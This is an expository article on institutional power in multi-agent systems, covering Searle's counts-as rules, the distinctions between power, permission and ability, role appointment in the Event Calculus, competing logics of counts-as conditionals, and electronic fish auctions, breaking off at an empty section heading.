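# Institutional power in multi-agent systems: how roles let software agents create institutional facts

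## Institutional facts, roles and the power to create them

Institutional power is an agent's capacity, under the rules of an institution, to create or change official facts by performing a designated act. For example, an auctioneer closes a sale by bringing down a hammer, and the chair of a meeting ends it by declaring it closed. Lawyers and philosophers studied this capacity in people long before computer scientists did. Since the 1990s, researchers on multi-agent systems, in which software agents interact, have used the concept to specify electronic markets, payment protocols and schemes for sharing scarce resources. In this literature, an institution is a set of rules, shared by a group of agents, that determines which acts have official effect, who can perform them with that effect, and what the members must or must not do.

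Raising a hand in an auction room is a physical event. It is also a bid only if an auction is under way, the house treats a raised hand as the signal for bidding, the lot is still open, and the person raising the hand is a bidder. A waiter who raises an arm to catch a colleague's eye makes the same movement but does not bid. In *Specifying Norm-Governed Computational Societies*, the computer scientists Artikis, Sergot and Pitt point out that "agent x made a bid" can mean either that x signalled a bid or that the current price of the item changed. An electronic auctioneer has to distinguish between the two, because only some of the signals it receives are eligible to win.

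### Brute facts and institutional facts

The usual terms for the difference come from the philosopher John Searle. In *Constitutive Rules*, he writes that brute facts can exist independently of any institution, while institutional facts require an institution that already exists. It is a brute fact that an arm went up or that one computer sent a message to another, but an institutional fact that someone made a bid. Searle took the idea of a brute fact from Elizabeth Anscombe. Hindriks explains in *Constitutive Rules, Language, and Ontology* that, for her, whether a fact is brute depends on what it is compared with. For example, sending a piece of paper is brute relative to sending a bill, and the paper is a bill only where people buy and sell.

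Searle (2006), in *Social Ontology*, gives the rules behind institutional facts a fixed form, "X counts as Y in context C." He illustrates this with a parable about a community that builds a wall around its dwellings. At first, the wall's physical structure keeps people out. Over time it decays into a line of stones that anyone could step across, but people still treat the line as a boundary they are not supposed to cross. The stones can keep people out only because the community accepts that they have a certain status.

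Such rules can build on one another. In Searle's example, making certain noises counts as uttering an English sentence, uttering that sentence counts as making a promise, and making the promise counts as undertaking a contract. In an auction, likewise, a raised hand counts as a bid, and the highest bid when the hammer falls counts as a purchase, so raising a hand can create a debt. The first step need not involve a physical object. After an objection from the philosopher Barry Smith, Searle granted that a corporation has its status even though no physical thing is the corporation.

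Searle calls rules of the "counts as" form constitutive and contrasts them with regulative rules. A regulative rule governs conduct that could go on without it. Etiquette may require a host to send invitations two weeks ahead, but hosts could send invitations two weeks ahead if no such etiquette existed. Nobody could checkmate an opponent without the rules of chess. The two kinds also differ in grammar, since a regulative rule typically has the form "Do X" or "If Y, do X", while a "counts as" rule contains no command. One consequence matters a good deal for software. An agent can break a regulative rule, but it is hard to see how a player could break the rule that defines checkmate. A player whose position does not meet the definition has simply not given checkmate. A failed bid can be like that too, with nobody at fault and no price changed. (Several critics hold that the distinction is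 only one of wording, and Hindriks partly agrees.)

Searle argues that institutional facts among people depend on collective acceptance. A twenty-dollar bill, for example, is money because people accept it as money. Software agents may not have such attitudes, and when rival developers built them, nobody can inspect their internals to check. Artikis and colleagues therefore specify an institution using only events that an observer could record, and a program works out from that record which institutional facts currently hold. The people involved can still accept or reject the rules, since they can read them before deciding whether to send in an agent.

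### Power, ability and permission

In *Human Social Reality and Language*, Searle holds that the purpose of institutional facts is to create power relations. His "deontic powers" include rights, permissions, obligations and duties, even the duty to pay a parking fine. Institutional power is the narrower capacity to create or modify institutional facts by performing a designated act. Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot, who formalised it in 1996, called it "institutionalised power". They saw it as a special case of one thing counting as another, in which the act counts only when a designated agent performs it.

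In an example from Artikis and colleagues, the chair closes a meeting by banging the table with a mallet. A guest is physically able to do the same, but the meeting continues because the guest lacks the power to close it. Artikis and colleagues call an act "valid" if the agent had the power to perform it at the time, and "invalid" if not. They concede that the label is awkward, since words like "valid" and "out of order" already have specific meanings in some settings, but they could find no neutral alternative.

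Permission differs from both power and ability. The standard illustration is a case described by the logician David Makinson, which Artikis and Sergot quote at length in *Executable Specification of Open Multi-Agent Systems*. Church authorities forbid a priest to marry a couple when only one of them belongs to the religion, unless both promise to raise their children in it. If the priest performs the ceremony without that promise, the couple are still married under the church's rules, because the priest had the power to marry them despite lacking permission. The priest may, however, face a reprimand or worse. Jones and Sergot added a variation in which the priest is too ill to conduct any ceremony, and so keeps the power to marry the couple but loses the ability.

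Permission without power is less familiar, and Artikis and Sergot find it in online trade. Suppose the rules of a marketplace empower merchants to quote a price only to customers who have asked for one, but also permit each merchant a limited number of unsolicited quotes. A merchant who sends an unsolicited quote within the limit faces no penalty, but the quote is in effect an advertisement, and the customer cannot turn it into a contract by accepting it.

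Artikis and colleagues insist that power and permission have no fixed relationship in general. A designer may permit every agent to use whatever powers it has, but they think it is sometimes worthwhile to forbid an agent to use a power it keeps. This separation gives a designer several ways to deal with, say, bids made out of turn. The system can block their transmission, which removes the ability to make them, or narrow the definition of a valid bid so that they have no effect, which removes the power. Jones and Sergot used the word regimentation for both kinds of strategy, which make an act against the rules impossible or ineffective. The designer can instead use enforcement, which leaves ability and power alone but forbids the act and punishes it, perhaps by taking away the offender's power to enter other auctions. Artikis and colleagues think a system will usually need enforcement, because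 opportunities for effective regimentation are very limited.

### Why powers belong to roles

House rules for an auction define the roles of auctioneer and bidder without naming who fills them. A role is a position that carries powers, permissions and obligations for whoever occupies it. Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis write in *Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions* that an institution's rules specify who is eligible to make decisions, generally by picking out the occupant of a designated role rather than a specific agent. Human institutions work the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Institutions* treats an organisation as a structure of differentiated roles that people occupy, and notes that the United States Supreme Court could have had other members than it did. Individual occupants still matter. Winston Churchill's character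 influenced the wartime British government, although his powers came with the office.

The case for roles is stronger in software because many multi-agent systems are open. "Open" often means that agents may enter or leave at any time. Artikis and Sergot use it to mean that nobody outside knows the members' internal design, the members need not share a goal, and nobody can predict their behaviour in advance. Both kinds of openness are reasons not to attach a power to a named agent. If only agent 17 could accept bids and it crashed, sales would stop until somebody rewrote the rules. Pitt and colleagues say a system must be able to change the occupant of a role when the appointed agent leaves, performs badly or incorrectly, or can no longer carry out its duties.

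Artikis and colleagues define a role by the preconditions an agent must satisfy to be eligible for it and the constraints that govern the agent once it occupies the role. Outsiders can't inspect an agent's code, so they must be able to check the preconditions some other way, such as by reading a certificate the agent presents. Separate constraints apply to the assignment of roles, such as a rule that an auction house has at most one auctioneer at a time. An agent that stops being a merchant loses every power that came with the role, including the power to quote prices, even though its software may still be able to send quotes.

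### Appointment as an exercise of power

An agent's status as auctioneer is itself an institutional fact. The agent is the auctioneer because someone with the power to appoint it performed an act that counted as doing so, not because of anything in its code. In *The Design of Intelligent Socio-Technical Systems*, Jones, Artikis and Pitt list appointment among the ordinary powers of public officials, alongside marrying couples and validating wills. Some officials can appoint other people to roles, including roles that carry powers of their own. The appointer's power normally comes from a role too, and so from an earlier appointment.

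The chain is clear in the system that Pitt and colleagues specify, which follows the political economist Elinor Ostrom's account of communities that manage a shared resource. A gatekeeper admits members, and a head appoints the gatekeeper. The specification contains no act by which anyone becomes head. Pitt and colleagues leave that to another "decision arena", Ostrom's term for a setting in which some rules can change while the rules one level up stay fixed. Rule-making involves the same kind of chain. King (2016), in *Governing Governance*, a doctoral thesis on formal models of institutions, observes that governments can enact legislation only by following law-making procedures they already have.

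The chain must eventually end in something other than an exercise of power. Searle holds that a particular item of property normally presupposes a general institution of property, but he makes an exception for an institution that people are creating from scratch. No prior office exists in that case, and on his account the new arrangement depends entirely on people recognising it. Software designers can solve the problem more easily by writing the first appointments into the starting conditions. Artikis and colleagues do this when they specify the contract-net protocol, in which a manager invites bids for a task and awards it to a bidder. They assume that the agents received their roles before the run began, and they keep those roles constant throughout, partly because extra rules for changing roles would slow the computation. This is reasonable for a short tender, but it provides no way to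 replace a manager that stops responding halfway through. A system meant to outlast its first leader also needs rules for appointing a successor.

### Power in law and in computing

Lawyers had made most of these distinctions much earlier. Jones and colleagues trace the study of such powers to Wesley Newcomb Hohfeld, an American legal theorist who in 1913 separated several relations that courts had lumped together under the word "right". One was power, a person's control over a legal relation with someone else. Its counterpart was liability, the position of the person whose legal relations the power-holder can change. If A posts a letter offering to sell B land for ten thousand dollars, B can bind both of them by posting an acceptance. Before B accepts, A has no duty to B but has a liability, because B can create a duty until the offer lapses or A withdraws it.

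Hohfeld also distinguished legal power from the physical power to do what exercising it requires, and from the privilege of doing so. A landowner who has promised Y not to sell to Z still has the legal power to sell to Z, but breaches a duty to Y by using it. Like Makinson's priest, the landowner has the power to act without the permission. The notion of liability covers an agent's exposure to the powers of others, which a list of its own powers would miss. If the head of a group can expel members, then every member has a liability to expulsion, and an agent deciding whether to join has reason to consider others' powers as well as its own.

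In the 1990s, Yoram Moses, Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz studied "social laws" for multi-agent systems, which are sets of prohibitions that, if obeyed, let agents share an environment and still pursue their goals. Such prohibitions can keep two robots from colliding, but they can't make a message count as a bid. In 1993, Jones and Sergot instead treated computer systems as normative systems, in which what agents do can differ from what they ought to do, and their 1996 paper added the account of institutional power. Around 2000, Marc Esteva and colleagues specified "electronic institutions" built from roles and structured conversations. In the same years, Munindar Singh argued that an agent's messages should have meanings that an outsider can verify, and that public commitments are a sounder basis for those meanings than private beliefs and intentions. Institutional power meets Singh's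 requirement because an observer can establish who held which role when a message was sent.

Jones and colleagues complain that computer scientists have often borrowed the words for these ideas without clearly explaining what they mean. One of their examples is role-based access control, a standard way of managing what the users of a computer system may do. Its designers introduce a role as a basis for assigning permissions, but soon describe roles in terms of authority, responsibilities and qualifications, none of which is a permission. They also criticise a 2010 model of "normative power" by Nir Oren, Michael Luck and Simon Miles, in which "professor(x)" means that any agent in the professor role can exercise a power, such as the power to oblige a student to write a conference paper. What exercising the power amounts to is explained only in English, not in the logic. The criticism seems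 fair, and it is reasonable to demand that any notation explicitly connect the act, the power and the resulting fact.

### The Event Calculus

The Event Calculus, which Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot introduced in 1986, is one notation that does so. It describes a world in terms of events, which happen at particular times, and fluents, which are properties whose values can change over time, such as who is head or whether a ballot is open. Some rules state which events *initiate* a value of a fluent and which events *terminate* it. The expression *holdsAt* states that a fluent has a given value at a given time, which is true if an earlier event initiated that value and nothing has terminated it since. Given a dated list of events, a program can work out every role, power and obligation in force at any moment.

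Pitt and colleagues have a rule for the appointment of a monitor, an officer who reports on the resource and on the members' use of it. With fuller names for the variables, it reads:

`assign(Appointer, Candidate, Inst) initiates role_of(Candidate, monitor, Inst) = true at Time`
`← pow(Appointer, assign(Appointer, Candidate, Inst)) = true holdsAt Time`

The arrow means "if", and "pow" stands for institutional power. Under this rule, an agent becomes a monitor of the institution when another agent assigns it to that role, if the assigning agent has the power to do so at that time. Without that power, the event still goes into the record, but this rule gives it no effect. Pitt and colleagues use "noise" for the equivalent case in which an agent outside the institution demands a share of the resource.

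A companion rule states where the appointer's power comes from:

`pow(Appointer, assign(Appointer, Candidate, Inst)) = true holdsAt Time`
`← role_of(Candidate, member, Inst) = true holdsAt Time ∧ role_of(Appointer, head, Inst) = true holdsAt Time`

The appointer has the power at any time when the candidate is a member and the appointer is head (the sign ∧ means "and"). The capitalised words are variables, so any agent that becomes head acquires the power, and any agent that stops being head loses it. In Artikis and Sergot's version of the calculus, a fluent does not yet hold at the instant of the event that initiates it, and it still holds at the instant of the event that terminates it. A head appointed at time 5 therefore cannot appoint a monitor at time 5, while a head dismissed at time 9 can still make a valid appointment at time 9. A designer can use the predicate *initially* to state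 that the first head is head at time 0, without an event that appoints it.

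## How logic represents one act counting as another

The Event Calculus rules for appointing a monitor let a program compute what an appointment changes, but they don't determine what follows in general when one act counts as another. If a raised hand counts as a bid, and a bid counts as accepting the house's conditions of sale, it seems to follow that a raised hand counts as accepting them. It is less clear whether raising a hand to scratch an itch still counts as a bid, or whether someone who talks a friend into raising a hand has also bid. Jones and Sergot's 1996 paper was the first attempt at a logic that answers such questions. *Constitutive Norms and Counts-as Conditionals* (Grossi and Jones, 2013) compares seven families of proposals, and a single bid at an auction can illustrate most of the differences between them.

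### Jones and Sergot's logic

Jones and Sergot use a conditional, `A ⇒s B`, for "A counts as B in institution s". The subscript is there because a gesture can be a bid in one auction house and nothing at all in the next. They add an operator, `Ds`, for what holds by the institution's lights, so that `Ds B` means roughly that s recognises B. From the logic of action they take a further operator, `Ea`. The formula `Ea A` means that agent a brings it about that A, and leaves out how a does it. With `hand` for "a's hand is up" and `bid` for "a has a bid on the lot", the rule of the house becomes:

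`Ea hand ⇒s Ea bid`

In words, a's bringing it about that the hand is up counts, in s, as a's bringing it about that there is a bid. Jones and Sergot represent an institutional power by a formula of this form, in which the agent appears on both sides. Searle's rule that a line of stones counts as a boundary includes nobody's act, so it gives nobody a power. *Constituting Power* (Roversi, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion without the logic. The boundary mainly imposes a duty not to cross it, and people value some statuses, such as victory in a game, for their own sake. Constitutive rules and power-conferring rules therefore only partly overlap.

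The conditional obeys only a few principles. Logically equivalent statements can replace each other on either side of it, and three further laws hold:

- If `A ⇒s B` and also `A ⇒s C`, then `A ⇒s (B ∧ C)`.
- If `A ⇒s B` and also `C ⇒s B`, then `(A ∨ C) ⇒s B`.
- If `A ⇒s B` and also `B ⇒s C`, then `A ⇒s C`.

If a raised hand counts as a bid and also as a promise to pay, then by the first law it counts as both together. If a raised hand and a nod each count as a bid, then by the next law "a hand or a nod" does too (the sign ∨ means "or"). The last law, transitivity, gives the expected answer about the conditions of sale. Jones and Sergot accepted transitivity based on Alvin Goldman's theory of action, in which one act can generate another by convention. Grossi and Jones report that later logicians have disputed transitivity but have hardly criticised the other principles.

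Two axioms connect the conditional to what the institution recognises:

`(A ⇒s B) → Ds(A → B)`
`(A ⇒s B) → (A → Ds A)`

According to the first, if A counts as B in s, then s recognises "if A then B". According to the second, if A counts as anything in s, then s recognises A whenever A happens. The operator `Ds` belongs to the standard KD family of modal logics. An institution that recognises both "if A then B" and A must therefore recognise B (axiom K). It never recognises a contradiction (axiom D), and it recognises every truth of logic.

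These pieces are enough to derive a bid from a gesture:

1. `Ea hand ⇒s Ea bid`. This is the house rule.
2. `Ea hand`. This is the brute fact that a raised a hand.
3. `Ds Ea hand`, from 1 and 2, because the institution recognises an act that counts as something in it.
4. `Ds(Ea hand → Ea bid)`, from 1, by the axiom that turns a "counts as" rule into a recognised implication.
5. `Ds Ea bid`, from 3 and 4, by axiom K.
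6. `Ds bid`, from 5, because an agent that brings something about succeeds (`Ea bid → bid`) and `Ds` extends to whatever follows logically.

Grossi and Jones call this pattern institutional detachment and illustrate it with an official who pronounces a couple married. The derivation gives `Ds bid`, which means that the auction house recognises a bid, but it does not give plain `bid`. Another house with different rules may not recognise one.

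### Inferences the logic refuses

In ordinary logic, an "if" statement that is true stays true when conditions are added. If rain makes the street wet, then rain on a Tuesday makes the street wet. Jones and Sergot reject this rule, known as strengthening the antecedent, for "counts as" because it would give institutional power to people who lack it. Their example is a person who influences an official into performing a marriage ceremony. In the auction, suppose that a friend, f, persuades a to raise a hand, which gives `Ef Ea hand`. Because bringing something about entails that it is so, this formula entails `Ea hand`, and is therefore equivalent to `Ea hand ∧ Ef Ea hand`. Strengthening the house rule would give `(Ea hand ∧ Ef Ea hand) ⇒s Ea bid`, and substituting the shorter equivalent would give `Ef Ea hand ⇒s Ea bid`. The friend's persuasion would then count as a's making the bid. Jones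 and Sergot write that "Institutional power is not transferable in that way".

Jones and Sergot also do not allow the consequent to be weakened. If a raised hand counts as a bid, it should not also count as "a bid or a drink of water", although the second statement follows from the first. This restriction applies only to the conditional. `Ds` extends to logical consequences, so `Ds bid` still yields `Ds(bid ∨ water)`. In *A Defeasible Logic of Institutional Agency*, Governatori and Rotolo use the same example to argue for a narrower operator that covers only institutional facts. They concede that Jones and Sergot intended `Ds` to cover every constraint on an institution, including logical and causal ones, and on that reading deriving "a bid or a drink of water" does little harm.

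Reflexivity, the principle that everything counts as itself, is also missing. A raised hand counts as a bid, but a rule that it counts as a raised hand would be pointless.

### Classification or constitution

Jones and Sergot chose axioms by considering how people use the phrase "counts as". Davide Grossi, John-Jules Meyer and Frank Dignum began with an account of what makes a "counts as" statement true. In 2006 they asked whether such a statement classifies things or constitutes them. Their work produced four separate readings of "counts as".

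The simplest treats "counts as" as sorting. A context s is a set of possible situations, those in which the house's rules hold, and `[s]A` means that A is true in all of them. The bid becomes:

`[s](hand → bid)`

In the context, every situation that contains a raised hand also contains a bid. Roversi quotes a rule of this kind from the legal philosopher Neil MacCormick: "Broken bottles count as weapons in pub brawls". The rule adds broken bottles to the existing category of weapons.

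Under this reading, a raised hand would also count as any truth of logic, such as "it is raining or it is not", because such truths hold in every situation. Proper classification excludes these cases by requiring that the implication fail in at least one possible situation. The formula is `[s](hand → bid) ∧ ¬[U](hand → bid)`, where `[U]` means "in every possible situation".

An ascriptive reading requires that the rule introduce a new concept. The rule does this if the implication would no longer hold throughout the context once the vocabulary of its second half was disregarded. For example, without the house's word "bid", a raised hand no longer implies a bid. In the constitutive reading, the implication belongs to a set of rules that defines the context. All these rules hold in every situation inside the context, and at least one fails in every situation outside it. A raised hand is then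 a bid because that rule helps define what an auction at this house is.

Grossi and Jones compare the formal properties of these readings with those of the 1996 logic:

| Principle | Jones and Sergot | Classification | Proper classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| A counts as A | no | yes | no |
| If A counts as B, then A together with C counts as B | no | yes | no |
| If A counts as B, then A counts as "B or C" | no | yes | no |
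| If A counts as B, then A also counts as anything that B counts as | yes | yes | no |
| If A counts as B, and A together with B counts as C, then A counts as C | no | yes | yes |

Proper classification and the 1996 logic both block strengthening of the antecedent, but for different reasons. Under proper classification, "a raised hand together with a bid" does not count as a bid because it implies one in every possible situation. However, in every situation of the context where the friend f makes agent a raise a hand, there is a bid by a, and this does not hold in general. Proper classification therefore makes the friend's persuasion count as a's bid, which is the result Jones and Sergot wanted to avoid. The reading is better suited to stating what is true in an auction than to stating who has the power to make it true.

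In return, Grossi and colleagues reduce "counts as" to familiar operators, and they have proved that their proof rules capture exactly the statements their models make valid. They also handle context differently. In Jones and Sergot's logic, once the auction house has the rule `Ea hand ⇒s Ea bid`, `Ds bid` follows even if agent `a` raises a hand in the street, unless the designer writes "the auction is open" into the antecedent. Grossi and colleagues' logic yields plain `bid`, but only in a situation where the rules that define the context hold. Those rules may not hold in the street, in which case `bid` does not follow.

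In *Count-as Conditionals*, Yamada asks whether discussions of how one act counts as another pay enough attention to the difference between a particular context and its type. The letter s, which represents the context, might stand for Tuesday's furniture sale or for all sales of that type. The difference matters if Tuesday's auctioneer requires bidders to use numbered cards that day only, because the rule then applies to that sale but not to others of its type.

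### A raised hand that scratches a head

Logicians often argue that "counts as" rules have exceptions by citing a person at an open auction who raises a hand only to scratch their head. Jones and Sergot's refusal to strengthen the antecedent does not prevent this from counting as a bid. Their house rule does not entail that a raised and scratching hand counts as a bid, but the person has still raised a hand, so the six-step derivation goes through and the house recognises a bid. If the designer adds a rule that a scratching hand counts as no bid, the house recognises both a bid and the absence of one, which axiom D forbids. The designer must instead add "and is not scratching" to the original rule, and do the same for every exception found later. In *Constitutive Norms in the Design of Normative Multiagent Systems*, Boella and van der Torre report this objection from Jonathan Gelati and colleagues,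 who thought it a serious limitation that exceptions could not override the conclusions of "counts as" rules.

Governatori and Rotolo, who worked with Gelati, turned to defeasible logic, in which a rule can lose to a stronger one. A theory in this logic consists of facts, rules and a ranking of some rules above others. The auction rule and its exception become:

`r1: raises_hand, auction_begun ⇒ bids`
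`r2: raises_hand, scratches_head ⇒ ¬bids`
`r2 > r1`

To prove a conclusion, the program needs a rule for it whose conditions are all provable. For every rule with the opposite conclusion, it must also show either that one of the rule's conditions is unprovable or that a stronger applicable rule for the original conclusion beats it. When agent a raises a hand in an open auction and nothing indicates scratching, one of r2's conditions is unprovable, so the bid stands. If scratching is added to the facts, r2 applies, r1 is too weak to beat it, and the program concludes that there is no bid. A designer can instead replace r2 with a "defeater", a rule that blocks the conclusion "bids" without establishing its opposite.

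Governatori and Rotolo separate "counts-as" rules from "results-in" rules, which record what an agent's acts bring about. In their example, a raised hand in an open auction counts as bidding, and bidding in an open auction results in an offer. The program may then infer that the agent brought about the offer. If a designer replaced both rules with a single counts-as rule from a raised hand in an open auction to an offer, the program could still infer that there was an offer, but not that the agent brought it about. Under their conditions, a counts-as rule supports that second conclusion only if the agent brought about everything in the rule's antecedent, and the bidder did not open the auction. They mention a looser condition as an alternative.

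Their definition of an attempt gives an odd result. An agent attempts something if some chain of rules would lead to it when conflicts are ignored. Rule r1 supplies such a chain for the person scratching, so the theory implies that this person attempted to make an offer. That is reasonable if the person meant to bid and did it clumsily, but not if they were only scratching an itch.

The system's practical advantage is speed. In *A Computational Framework for Institutional Agency*, Governatori and Rotolo extend it to several agents and prove that a program can derive all the conclusions of a theory in time proportional to the theory's size. The drawback is partly philosophical. Defeasible logics are closely related to a style of reasoning that includes reflexivity, which they admit is awkward if the generation of one act by another is supposed to be a relation between different things.

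### The institution as an agent with beliefs

Boella and van der Torre also allow exceptions, but they focus mainly on how constitutive rules work together with obligations. They treat the normative system as if it were an agent, with constitutive rules as its beliefs and regulative rules as its goals. They offer this as a metaphor, and insist that the beliefs and goals are public, since the members collectively attribute them to the system. A raised hand counts as a bid in a given context if the system believes that a raised hand has a bid as its consequence there.

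For an auction house that forbids bidders to withdraw their bids, the two kinds of rule might be:

`belief: hand ∧ open → bid`
`goal: bid → ¬withdraw`

Boella and van der Torre hold that the goal creates an obligation only if the system also aims to treat a withdrawal as a violation and to punish it. The system must also prefer that there be no violations and no punishment without a violation, and the bidder must dislike the punishment. The system still decides whether to recognise a violation, so an offence may go unpunished.

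They compute the consequences with input/output logic, in which rules turn a set of inputs into a set of outputs that does not automatically include the inputs. Given `hand` and `open`, the beliefs produce only `bid`. They leave out reflexivity because they consider brute facts and legal categories different kinds of thing. The program then passes `bid` and the original brute facts to the goals, which determine what `a` must not do. Unlike Jones and Sergot, they let rules take on extra conditions. They rank beliefs to handle exceptions, so a rule about scratching can override the general one.

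Boella and van der Torre compare constitutive rules to abstract data types in programming, which let a programmer change how a program stores data without rewriting the code that uses it. An auction house can start accepting electronic bids by adding one belief, without changing its rule against withdrawal. Their model has no formula for power, so a designer who needs to know which agents can make a bid must work it out from the rules. Their later paper, *A Logical Architecture of a Normative System*, adapts Jones and Sergot's conditional and connects it to logics of obligation and permission.

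### Writing roles into the logic

A classification is true or false of a situation, whereas a bid changes the situation. *Revisiting Constitutive Rules* (2018) makes a related criticism of the literature, which mostly treats "counts as" as a way of sorting things into categories, although the phrase also covers acts that create, modify or destroy institutional facts. Herzig, Lorini and Troquard, in *A dynamic logic of institutional actions*, deal with change directly. They represent the world as a database of physical and institutional facts, and an action as an instruction to set a fact to true or false. Agents can set only physical facts. Institutional facts change when a physical action counts as changing them, and it counts only for an agent in the right role:

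`hand←true  counts in role bidder as  bid←true`

An agent's role is an institutional fact in the database, and its ability to perform an action is a physical fact. Suppose agent a and a waiter can both raise a hand, but only agent a is a bidder. When agent a raises a hand, the program sets `hand` to true, looks up the agent's roles, finds the rule for bidders and sets `bid` to true. When the waiter raises a hand, the program sets `hand` to true, finds no bidder role and leaves the institutional facts unchanged. Jones and Sergot could get the same result by adding "a is a bidder" to the antecedent of their rule, but their logic does not require this. Herzig and colleagues make the role part of every "counts as" statement.

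The logic distinguishes causing from counting as. Pressing a key may cause a computer to send a message, and the message may count as a bid. If the key press causes the message, the logic lets the key press count as the bid too. But if raising a hand counts as a bid, and a bid counts as accepting the conditions of sale, the program does not automatically treat raising a hand as accepting them. Herzig and colleagues leave transitivity optional, so the designer has to list that effect separately.

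Herzig and colleagues apply the logic to farmers who draw water from three basins, the third of which supplies a town with drinking water. By putting up a prohibition sign at a basin, a policeman removes every farmer's permission to pump there, but a farmer whose field has a pipe to that basin is still able to pump. The logic can therefore represent one agent's power over another's permissions while keeping both power and permission distinct from ability.

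Their definition of power, however, mixes it with ability. An agent has the institutional power to achieve a result if the result already holds, or if the agent is physically able to achieve it by one of a given set of actions. A bidder whose arm is in plaster therefore keeps the role but loses the power, whereas for Jones and Sergot the priest too ill to conduct a wedding kept his power. The definition also gives the waiter the "power" to achieve any bid that has already been made. A designer who wants the older concept can recover it from the role and the "counts as" rule, and ignore the defined operator.

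When an agent holds more than one role, the program applies the rules for all of them and cannot record which role the agent is acting in. If a gesture has one effect for bidders and another for auctioneers, an agent who holds both roles produces both effects. Herzig and colleagues rule out only the case in which one act would make the same fact both true and false.

Deciding whether a statement in this logic can be true is NP-complete, as it is in ordinary propositional logic. The problem is no harder partly because the "counts as" rules are fixed. Agents may gain and lose roles, but no action can add or repeal a rule. King, Dignum and Jonker study changes to rules, including rules that change other rules retroactively. In one of their cases, a monarch enacts a law that all fences must be white. Parliament then repeals the monarch's power to enact laws, with effect from an earlier date,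 which also undoes the fence law.

### Whether regulative rules could do the same work

All these logics rest on the assumption that "counts as" deserves a logic of its own. In 1957 the Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross gave a reason to doubt this, in a story about an invented tribe. Its members believe that anyone who eats the chief's food becomes tû-tû, and that anyone who is tû-tû must undergo a purification ceremony. It follows that anyone who eats the chief's food must undergo the ceremony, a conclusion that doesn't contain the word "tû-tû". Ross thought the word referred to nothing, and that legal terms such as "claim" and "ownership" worked the same way. For example, instead of saying that a loan creates a claim and that a claim requires payment on the due date, one could say that a loan requires payment on the due date.

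Ross conceded that such words save labour. For example, an auction house might accept three signals (a raised hand, a nod and an electronic message) and attach four consequences to each. Without the word "bid", it would need twelve rules, one for each pairing of signal and consequence. Using the word reduces these to seven, three that define a bid and four that set out its consequences. On this view, constitutive rules are a convenient way of presenting regulative rules, with some definitions added. Roversi says that Frank Hindriks and Francesco Guala made a very similar argument in 2015.

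Boella and van der Torre formally support part of this. They describe a society in which nobody may trespass on property, and fencing a field makes it property unless the field is beside a river. They then write a second set of rules that doesn't use the concept of property but forbids trespassing on fenced fields and permits it beside a river. They sketch a proof that the same acts are violations under both sets. In each, trespassing on a fenced field is a violation that brings a sanction, unless the field is beside a river.

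The equivalence is limited because it compares only violations. An auction also has rules about who can accept a bid, close a lot or appoint another auctioneer, and an agent that attempts one of these without the power may violate nothing. A purely regulative version would have to trace every such power to the duties it eventually affects. This is easy for a fenced field but much harder for an office whose holders each appoint the next, because the rule would have to describe every sequence of appointments that could lead to the current holder. Defining the "head" of the office in terms of the previous head solves this problem, but it brings back the kind of term the reduction was meant to remove.

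Roversi defends constitutive rules on other grounds. He first concedes that constitutive and regulative rules do not differ in structure, because people can use the same sentence in both ways. On a park sign, "Well-educated people do not step onto flowerbeds" is an instruction to visitors, but in a handbook of etiquette it helps to define what being well educated is. "Bishops must move diagonally" has the form of a command, yet it helps to make a chess piece a bishop. In his view, the reduction loses the reason why these conditions go with those consequences, which depends on the status and on the practice that gives the status its point. He also denies that constitutive rules are mere definitions, because their purpose is to guide how people interact with something, not how they use a word.

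Rotolo offers some support with the sentence "This piece of paper counts as a five euro bill", which states no obligation but presupposes an institution meant to guide behaviour. These replies are more convincing about how people understand an institution than about how it behaves. Two auction sites could penalise exactly the same conduct even if only one site's rules included the concept of a bid. For a designer, the better argument against the reduction is that powers and appointments are very hard to write down without names for the statuses involved.

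### Whose acceptance counts

Jones and Sergot's logic also has no way to represent the collective acceptance that Searle appeals to. The letter s names an institution, and the logic derives what that institution's rules imply. In 2009, Emiliano Lorini and colleagues tried to represent acceptance with an operator for what a group accepts when its members act as members of an institution. As Grossi and Jones present it, a raised hand counts as a bid in s if every group of agents, acting as members of s, accepts that a raised hand implies a bid. Some group in some institution must also fail to accept this, which rules out truths that everyone accepts everywhere.

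Since a single agent is also a group, this definition gives every member a veto. If one bidder does not accept that raised hands are bids, then raised hands are not bids for anyone. Unanimous acceptance is demanding even for people, and for programs it is also hard to check. The operator requires only a set of situations compatible with what the group accepts, not consciousness, so one could say that a program accepts the rule if its code treats raised hands as bids. But in an open system nobody can inspect the code. Boella and van der Torre make the content of the rules public, which helps, but they too hold that the normative system exists only because all the agents collectively accept it.

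None of these logics settles whose acceptance matters when the members are programs. One test is whose refusal would stop a bid from having its effects. If a single bidding program fails to treat a rival's message as a bid, the auction continues, and that program will probably fail to win the lot. If the company running the auction refuses to record the message, its books contain no bid. If the programs' owners and the courts refuse to honour any sale the company records, its books no longer create debts. This suggests that the acceptance that matters comes mainly from people, and that a program can bid without accepting anything.

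Owners who have read the house rules and sent in their programs can be said to have accepted in advance whatever bids the rules produce. Searle's theory allows this, since on his account a particular piece of property normally depends on a general institution of property. The argument is weaker when the programs can change the rules while they run, because the owners have then accepted a procedure for making rules and may never have seen the rule under which their program lost its role.

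## The electronic auction house and its successors

The claim that owners accept an auction's rules in advance is easiest to defend when they can read all the rules first and the bidding programs cannot change them. The electronic institutions that researchers at the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute in Barcelona began to develop in the late 1990s meet both conditions. The researchers modelled them on the fish auction at Blanes, a port in Catalonia, which Noriega describes in detail in *Regulating Virtual Interactions*. The auction house labels each box of fish with its weight, variety and quality, and offers the boxes in the order the boats entered port. An auctioneer calls out falling prices until a buyer says "mine". The buyer pays the house before taking the fish away, and the house pays the fisherman and charges a commission.

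An early system, Fishmarket, copied this procedure almost directly but needed some changes for software bidders. Programs react much faster than people, so the designers had to adjust the clock that governs the falling price. Two programs with the same buying strategy could also keep making identical bids forever unless the house had a way to break ties. A later system, MASFIT, connected real auctions in several ports. Buyers in the room bid as before, while remote buyers, or teams of programs acting for them, bid in the same rounds.

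### Roles, scenes and transitions

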